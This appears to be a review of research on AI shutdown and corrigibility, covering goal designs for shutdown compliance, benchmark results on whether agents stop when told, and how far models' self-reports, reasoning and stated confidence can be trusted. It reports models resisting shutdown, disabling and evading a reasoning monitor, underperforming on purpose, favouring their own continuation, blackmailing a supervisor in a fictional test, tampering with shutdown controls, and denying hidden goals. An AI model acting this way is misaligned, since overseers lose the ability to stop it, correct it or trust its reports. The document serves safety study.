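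| Shutdown as the goal | Get itself shut down | What counts as shutdown, and whether it has happened |

### Planning as if it could refuse

Hudson's transformation takes an existing goal and rewrites it so that the agent has no reason to avoid updates, which are authorized changes to its goal. Shutdown counts as an update. There are three steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost.
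2. Reward each action according to how well the agent predicts it would serve the original goal *if the agent refused updates*. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses, and it cares only about the current reward.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 10. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance that someone asks it to shut down, which would leave it with 0. A detour past a button that blocks these requests reduces the target's value to 9. The bonus for accepting a request is 0.1.

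| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update; POST has no such guarantee.

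Misjudging how likely a request is doesn't affect the robot's choice, because the robot calculates what would happen if it refused. But it has to believe that refusing would work. If it thought refusals failed 30% of the time, the direct route would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, or 8.6 with the bonus. The detour would be worth 9.1, so the robot would take it and block the requests. A robot that always accepts never experiences refusing, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. Hudson suggests that during training, choosing to accept should take effect only some of the time, so that the agent can learn what refusing leads to.

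Hudson tested the transformation on two grids. In the first, the agent was supposed to disable an unauthorized source of shutdown signals and leave the authorized one alone. Agents with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents that had standard training, an added reward for updates, or a requirement to accept every update almost never did. In the second, an agent picked fruit and received an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. The transformation came closest to the intended behavior, although a large reward for updates did about as well.

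In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they cheated about as often, but the rate of disabling the monitor fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

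The models had only read a description of the goal, so the experiment mostly shows that they could understand and would follow it. It doesn't test whether training would instill the goal. Hudson also notes that an agent may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of something else, which the transformation doesn't address.

### Ranking safety above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* derives a version of Thornley's result from the way an agent adds up its goals. If obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150, the agent gains by evading the instruction. Raising the value of obeying to 1,000 only works until a task is worth more than that. The paper proposes that the value of shutting down should depend on whether the human has asked for it, and that obeying should have *lexical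 priority*, so that the agent considers the task only when choosing among options that obey. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean" because no amount of the lower-priority value can match any amount of the higher-priority one.

The other two requirements in the title concern whether the agent defers to people. As in the off-switch game, the agent must represent its uncertainty about what an imperfect human wants. It must also allow for incomplete *human* preferences, whereas POST makes the agent's own preferences incomplete.

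Developers often train models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to choose, and may choose differently the next day. An agent that assumes people can always rank two options will treat the reversal as a mistake. In the earlier example, the overconfident robot stopped deferring once it thought the human was wrong 2% of the time, so a few such reversals could make it act on its own. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would keep the agent from counting them as mistakes.

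*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* works out a complete ranking with five values:

1. *Deference:* wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. *Switch access:* keep the off switch working.
3. *Truthfulness:* say only what is true.
4. *Caution:* avoid effects that close off future options.
5. *The task.*

The paper limits how much the task can be worth, so finite weights can enforce the ranking. Suppose the weights are 20, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task value is between −1 and 1. Deference, with a weight of 20, scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, which gives waiting a 40-point advantage. The other four values together can change the total by at most 8 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 27, so the agent always waits.

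Deference doesn't depend on the agent's predictions, but it makes the agent ask before every action. Caution, like switch access, relies on the agent's estimates, so an agent that wrongly thinks it can undo an action isn't penalized for taking it. Truthfulness depends on the real state of the world, which the agent sees only in part, so the safest way to satisfy it is to report observations or say nothing.

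The paper also bounds the chance of failure when an agent has learned these scores imperfectly. With the weights above, suppose that any breach of caution incurs at least half the maximum penalty, that the learned total is never off by more than 0.01, and that imperfect planning loses at most another 0.01. The agent then has at most about an 11% chance of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible. However, the 0.01 limit on the error in the learned total must hold in every situation. A sign error in the score for waiting would put the total off by 40, which is too much for the bound to guarantee anything.

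The theorem for longer tasks needs even more favorable conditions. It assumes that the safety margins exceed a threshold, which rises with how much the agent values the future. The smallest margin is always less than the weight on caution, and the threshold is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight, where γ is the value of the next round relative to this one. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that valued the next round at less than a ninth of this one would be of little use for long projects, which is the trade-off with patience that Thornley's third theorem describes.

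### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system violates Thornley's second condition because it will try to get its shutdown button pressed. Gunter and colleagues describe an earlier agent of this kind, which received a negative reward at every step until it reached a permanent "death" state worth 0. If it knew its environment, it shut itself down as soon as it could, which was fairly safe but not very useful.

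To get some work out of a system whose goal is to be shut down, Goldstein and Robinson would make shutdown hard to reach. Designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code, and offer to open the safe once the system had done its work. A system that couldn't hack would do the work to get the safe opened. The goal would also act as a tripwire, because a system that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down.

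*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* extends this idea to other dangerous abilities. Designers worried about unrestricted web access can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. The paper also considers giving the system a secondary goal to pursue if it can't shut down.

The system might instead behave so badly that people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown for misbehavior, in which operators keep the system running but cut its computing power until it can do almost nothing. Cooperating would then get the system fully shut down sooner. They consider the remaining failures fairly safe, because the system ends up off and its designers can try again. *Shutdown Safety Valves* describes a worse case, in which people depend on a system for years before it works out how to reach the shutdown button.

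Goldstein and Robinson argue that it may be impossible for a system with this goal to wrongly believe that it has already been shut down. Descartes held that anything that thinks can be certain that it exists. If shutting down means ceasing to exist, a thinking system can therefore be certain that it hasn't shut down. A system with another goal, such as making a thousand paperclips, can be wrong about having achieved it and may use more and more resources to check.

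The argument works only with that definition. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a more practical one, in which the system has shut down once its use of computing power falls below a threshold. The system has to measure this use, and a broken meter could read zero while the system runs at full speed. The system would then conclude that it had reached its goal and would have no reason to press the button. If it also had a secondary goal, it might pursue that goal using the ability that was supposed to trigger the shutdown. Also, not every program draws Descartes's inference, and software can record that it has shut down while it keeps running.

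The system can also make the opposite mistake of pressing the button and believing that it hasn't worked. *Shutdown Safety Valves* warns that if a press doesn't really stop the system, the system may keep pressing or gather resources to make sure the press works. A hard override behind the button prevents this by stopping the system before it can act on that belief.

Other errors can do harm before the system reaches the button. Training might teach it to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson also consider a system that regards every copy of itself, and every similar system, as part of itself. Such a system might try to destroy the world to make sure that every part of itself was off.

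## Do current AI models stop when told to, and does it depend on what they believe?

A language model acting as an agent usually receives a request to stop as more text in its context window. To comply, it has to notice the request, interpret it correctly and treat it as more important than its task. In tests, most of the recent models stop most of the time, but how often they do depends heavily on how the request is worded and whether the model believes it is genuine.

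### Math problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of math problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. ScienceAlert reports that models evaded the shutdown by changing permissions on the computer.

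According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% when the model was told that shutdown took priority over literally everything else.

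Thorstad doesn't think these results support much concern about catastrophe, because they come from a single harmless task and, once the models were instructed to comply, the problem was largely limited to Grok 4. That is fair, but the results are still bad news for anyone relying on a typed stop command, because they show that compliance can depend heavily on how the command is phrased.

### Misunderstanding as a cause

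Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, looks for the cause of the resistance in a close copy of the experiment. It uses a stricter test, in which a model complies only if it immediately runs the command that shuts it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 1,000 runs with each set of instructions:

| Instructions about shutdown | Complied immediately |
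|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

The third set of instructions cleared up two misunderstandings. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the math task, or at least save its progress. It also sometimes ran no command because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The stricter test counts that as a failure, even though the model was trying to comply.

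The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. All three models complied every time the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, even without the clarified instructions.

Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. This happened in 33% of the failures without advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with it. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

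Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment is better evidence of a risk of accidents than of a drive to survive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Some readers disagreed. One argued that the models recognized that shutdown would get in the way of their goal and merely cared more about explicit instructions. On this view, developers would have to forbid each kind of unwanted behavior separately. Another thought the original warning was clear enough, because someone who has agreed to let a stranger take their pen during a math quiz wouldn't normally hide it.

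Both sides accept that the models resisted in order to finish a task. They disagree about whether instructions will keep overriding that motive as models improve. For now, a clear instruction can work very well, but someone has to foresee the conflict and write the instruction. Schlatter's group had also tried to clarify its prompts, but some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested those prompts and found that they worked less well than its own.

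### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) takes recordings of agents at work, inserts a stop request partway through, and asks a model to respond. The recordings come from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming test tasks; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line test tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. It tests seven models on 50 recordings from each source, with six kinds of stop request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

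The requests were:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production incident that needed the agent's computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the requesting team had canceled the task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget, with an order to terminate

The agent could stop, defer, reject the request or check its signature. Its instructions identified a trusted operator by a cryptographic key. If the agent asked for a check, separate software tested whether the operator's key had signed this request for this task, and told the agent the result. Checking was optional and didn't by itself stop the agent, which still had to choose what to do.

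An agent failed to comply if it deferred, rejected the request or tried to continue the task. These are the failure rates:

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
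| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

A model's average failure rate can hide a serious weakness. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-incident requests but only 2% of the cancellations. The effect of timing also varied by model. Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 22% near the start of a recording to 3% near the end, mostly because it described fewer requests as suspicious, while DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Across the models, late failures on SWE-bench more often came with the explanation that the work was nearly finished.

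### Genuine requests and fake ones

Before adding the signature check, the researchers ran a smaller test in which the requests arrived as ordinary text with nothing to show who had sent them. The reported failure rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% for Qwen, 29.1% for Kimi and 23.0% for Fable 5.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the smaller test counts every reply that doesn't stop as a failure, while the main test leaves out replies that neither stop nor continue, such as empty or garbled ones. Counting those replies as failures in both tests gives a fairer comparison for Terminal-Bench. The last column shows how often each model stopped for a fake request that the researchers planted in a file or query result.

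| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

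Six of the seven models still did worse without the check. DeepSeek did much better without it, perhaps because the check came with a more complicated reply format. The increases on SWE-bench, counted the same way, are at most about 7 percentage points.

*ShutdownMod* concludes that agents with no way to check the source of a stop request can only trade obeying fake requests for ignoring real ones. Gemini and Qwen fit this description well, but the trade-off looks weaker in comparisons between real and fake requests with the same wording. All the fakes were copies of the overseer's emergency halt. Fable 5 obeyed 48 of 50 genuine versions of that message and only one fake, and Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed all 50 genuine versions and five fakes. These models could apparently often tell a real order from a copy in a file.

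A genuine stop request may also reach an agent through the data it is reading, so where a message appears is only a rough guide to whether it is genuine. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this by adding a halt notice to the output of a command that an agent had run on a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older models, didn't acknowledge the notice in any of 20 runs. They acknowledged it in all 20 when it arrived as a message in the conversation, but they didn't stop in either case. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time in the same setup.

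A model's belief about who has authority can also lead it to disregard a notice to leave. In another of Munirathinam's tests, a server displayed such a notice to AI agents. GPT-4o left in all five runs, but when its instructions said that the owner had authorized the work, it stayed in four out of five. Staying would be the right decision if that claim were true, but the model had no evidence for it beyond the instructions. Claude Code gave the server's notice more weight than the claim and left.

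### What a signature check leaves to the model

A valid signature shows who sent a request and which task it applies to. The agent still has to decide whether to check the signature, what it means and whether to obey the request.

Some agents that doubted a request didn't check it. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the non-compliant replies described the request as suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and in few of them had the agent used the check. Qwen failed to comply with 1.8% of the requests it had verified and 28.7% of the others. Checking may not have caused this difference, because Qwen chose which requests to check and may have been more willing to obey those.

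The check may not account for the whole improvement either. GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 7% of the Terminal-Bench requests but stopped for nearly all of them. The version without signatures also lacked the instructions about a trusted operator and a reminder that the request was signed. Telling the model that genuine stop requests exist may have helped on its own.

Other agents confirmed the signature and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant replies came after a successful check. That figure is high partly because agents checked most requests. They didn't comply with only about 1% of the requests they verified. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted."

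Some failures came from misunderstanding the request or the available commands. When a token-budget warning ordered Kimi to terminate, it planned to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures for which *ShutdownMod* had labeled a reason, the agent agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose "defer" instead of "terminate." A signature can't correct either mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind*, a 2026 study, found a related problem in web-browsing agents, which often continued on outdated assumptions after a user had revised or withdrawn a request.

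These explanations come from the agents' replies and may not be the real reasons. Many replies contained no explanation, including 52% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench.

*ShutdownMod* also doesn't show how often an agent would use the check to expose a fake, because fakes appeared only in the version without the check. A properly designed check should detect a fake, but only if the agent uses it.

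A hard override takes these decisions away from the agent. Munirathinam tried one, a program that ended the agent's run as soon as a halt notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to stop themselves. The program looked for a particular line of text, so a forged line would presumably have triggered it too. Having the program check a signature first would address this without relying on the agent's judgment.

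### What models hear about the consequences

In Google DeepMind's experiment, where the instructions were already clear, telling Gemini that a shutdown was permanent made no difference to whether it resisted. If models resisted shutdown in order to survive, being told this should make them resist more.

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026) examined a case that looked more like self-preservation. They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test to see whether it "can be deployed." A file said that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have to undergo "unlearning." R1 can score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

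In its reasoning, R1 often treated the phrase about deployment as an instruction to score low. When the researchers removed the phrase and made the section on consequences less prominent, R1's rate of low scores fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another, close to its ordinary error rate. o3's rate fell from 32% to 0% when they combined the changes. They conclude that confusion fully explains the behavior. That may be slightly too strong, because one version labeled the consequences as something for models to ignore, and the other moved them to the bottom of the file. Either change could have weakened a real motive as well as reducing confusion.

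Models seem to favor themselves when asked for advice about their own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that had slightly better test scores. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. Thirteen models recommended keeping the existing system when answering as that system, but replacing it when answering as the replacement, in more than 40% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%.

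How the prompt described the successor affected the result. One version of Qwen favored itself in both roles 77% of the time, but 68% when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. An instruction to accept replacement reduced the rate to 32%. The fine-tuning description reduced the rate from 33% to 17% for a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, but this is weaker evidence because that version's starting rate varied by about 15 points between runs. A model that gives biased advice about its replacement might still stop when told to.

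In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models as agents on seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In two of the tasks, the shortcut involved tampering with shutdown controls. Across all tasks and conditions, the models took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

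Describing the task as critical made no difference to the overall rate of rule-breaking, and adding existential stakes changed it by only half a percentage point. Blocking the approved procedure raised it from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. These models seem to have broken rules mainly when they found no permitted way to finish, which fits Google DeepMind's explanation better than a drive to survive. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models on three tasks, a reminder to report obstacles instead of working around them cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Giving the models an approved way to report obstacles worked equally well.

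In the best-known contrary example, Claude 4 read fictional emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the overall evidence from this research and one other study of self-preservation as weakly positive. It points out that a harmful act was the only way for the model to preserve its goal in the shutdown scenario, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given. Neither study tested subtler behavior, such as hiding abilities or acting to prevent a shutdown long before anyone proposed one.

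### Recorded work and suspected tests

*ShutdownMod* didn't run real agents. The software blocked any task commands a model proposed, and no process ended when a model chose to terminate. The method measures whether a model ignores a stop request, but can't show whether it would bypass one. For example, an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant. The tests also cover only software work, and only goals given to the agent in its instructions. A model that had acquired a goal of its own during training might behave differently.

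Models may also behave differently if they believe they are being tested. *ShutdownMod* had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the stop request, the estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the two judges rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as real work, though the models under test may have judged them differently.

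Suspecting a test can make a model more or less likely to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes treated the shutdown message as a puzzle to get around. In *Instrumental Choices*, a later Gemini model reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but their search could detect only suspicion that the models had stated.

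## How far can a system's reports about its own beliefs be trusted?

Overseers often rely on an AI agent's own words, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did when they looked for signs that models suspected they were being tested. A self-report is anything a system says about its beliefs, reasons or confidence, including its written reasoning. If a self-report is wrong, overseers may not use a working stop button when they should.

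### Four ways a report can mislead

A system may sincerely hold a false belief. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B. Gemma was explaining a program that contained a function, randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min." Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b," it made the mistake in one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Nothing suggests that it was hiding the right answer, so an honest report would have contained the same error.

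A system may also have no access to the state it is describing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of eight open-weight models and asked each one whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. A probe that read the activations directly detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the information was there.

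Training can reward a model for saying what pleases someone. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models whose Chinese developers train them to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 usually gives false answers but occasionally gives an accurate one, so it evidently has the information.

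Finally, a system may misreport on purpose. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 secret goals while it worked for a user. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more, and keep this confidential. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden goal, GPT-4.1 consistently denied it.

It is often hard to tell whether a system that makes a false report is lying or mistaken. Li and colleagues cite a press report that Replit's coding agent lied about deleting a database, but Lemkin, its user, thought it might not have known that the data was recoverable.

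Honesty training works best on the last two problems. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned models on honest answers unrelated to Chinese politics. Over ten attempts at each question, one Qwen3 model then revealed 73% of the known facts, up from 26%. No method they tried removed all the false answers. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. Its F1 score for admitting hidden goals rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 means that a model admits every goal and never invents one.

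Neither kind of training would have corrected Gemma's mistake about the function. Honesty doesn't give a model access to its activations either, although training for that specific skill can. A model trained to report alterations like Ferrara's correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's monitor for its own agents reads this text for signs of danger. One way to test the text is to plant a hint that changes a model's answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports these figures, extended the test to 12 open-weight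 models.

Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then repeated them with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model judged whether the reasoning behind the switch acknowledged the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of 10,276 switches, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

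Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that influenced their answers when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. A model's stated reasoning may therefore be a better guide to rule-breaking than to social pressure.

These rates also depend on how the reasoning is classified. A second method, applied to the same reasoning, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for one model. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, but used more explicit hints, so the difference isn't good evidence that models have improved.

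Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. A rougher keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Agents get much of their information from emails, files and search results, and their reasoning seems less complete about these sources. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether 15 open-weight models would tailor their answers to a user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model could learn the user's politics from a summary or infer them from raw material such as emails. The summary or raw material appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output.

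The reasoning counted as disclosure only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference. All 15 models disclosed this intention less often when the same text came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. The share of answers that followed the preference without disclosure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the text came through a tool.

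Telling models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common when the preference was in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna look for tailored answers. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With the reasoning included, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the reasoning raised it by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. Tailoring an opinion takes little planning, so reasoning may reveal more about a complicated plan such as a break-in.

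*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint it was given. It also warns that checks for particular words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. A hint might also tip a model toward one of two answers, which the model then genuinely works through. This is a fair defense of the reasoning as an explanation, but an overseer looking for a false belief needs to know what made the model favor that answer.

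### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Written reasoning is a product of a model's computation, and the model can read it like any other text. To test whether models can report on the computation itself, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted concepts into the activations of several Claude models:

1. Record the activations when the model reads "Tell me about bread," and subtract its average activations for other words. What remains represents "bread."
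2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts, and that they will do so in some trials.
3. Add the "bread" pattern to the activations in those trials, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. A report counted only if it came before the model used the injected word, because otherwise the model could have noticed the injection by reading its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming more agreeable.

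Models often added vivid descriptions, such as a thought feeling artificially placed. Lindsey warns that these descriptions may be invented, because the experiment verifies only that the model detected something and named it correctly.

Several groups have repeated the test on other models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that the ability emerges when developers train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Training models to refuse requests seems to suppress it, perhaps by teaching them to deny having thoughts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to notice injections. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests whether models that process images can separate what they saw from what researchers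 injected.

| Test | Model | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same | Gemma-3-27B with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen-32B without, then with, the document | 0.3%, then 39.9% | Up by 0.6% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Best of seven trained models | 95.5% | 0% |
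| *Did I See It or Think It?* | One image model, three versions of the prompt | 34.7%, 10% and 0% | 0 in 62 trials for each |

The hit rates aren't strictly comparable, because some tests required the model to name the concept and others only to notice a change. The three figures in the last row come from prompts with slightly different wording. The rate fell to 10% when the prompt omitted a sentence explaining the difference between thoughts and images, and to 0% when the question about injected content came before the one about visible content.

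Researchers also dispute what successful detections of injected concepts mean. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a trial in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections too. They couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate option for prompt manipulation. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is odd, not that their activations have changed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds a simpler possible explanation in small models, which is that injections can push them toward answering "yes" in general. It checks for this with questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

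A model's general sense that something is odd would still be useful to an overseer if it were reliable. Suppose something has altered one run in 100, and the model notices 20% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance that the run was altered falls only from 1% to 0.8%. A report that something is wrong can look far more informative than it is, because a model with a false alarm rate of 3% could get through 100 unaltered trials without a false alarm. At that rate, only about 6% of its alarms would be genuine.

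Systems also aren't told when real faults occur. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

### How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

An overseer could instead ask a model how sure it is. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. There are two common measures:

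- *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

The overconfident robot in the off-switch game gave actions a 99% chance of being good when they were good 60% of the time. If it reported that figure, both its calibration error and its Brier score would be about 0.39. A robot that always reported 60% would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24, but its owner still couldn't tell from its reports which actions to check.

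If that second robot moves to a garage full of unfamiliar objects, where only 30% of its actions are good, and keeps reporting a 60% chance that each action is good, its calibration error rises to 0.3 and its Brier score to 0.30. Its reports don't reveal the change. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that language models' self-assessments are also less informative on unfamiliar material than on familiar material. It suggests that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it.

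Calibration varies widely among current models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished questions, including some whose answers nobody could know. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right.

Small models can be badly overconfident. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 13.79% of math problems correctly and had a calibration error of 0.77, which is consistent with an average stated confidence of about 91%. Estimating confidence with probes or a second model helped on familiar tasks, but not reliably on unfamiliar coding and factual questions. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence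 and accuracy on long scientific questions, because models gave the same few high scores almost regardless of whether they were right.

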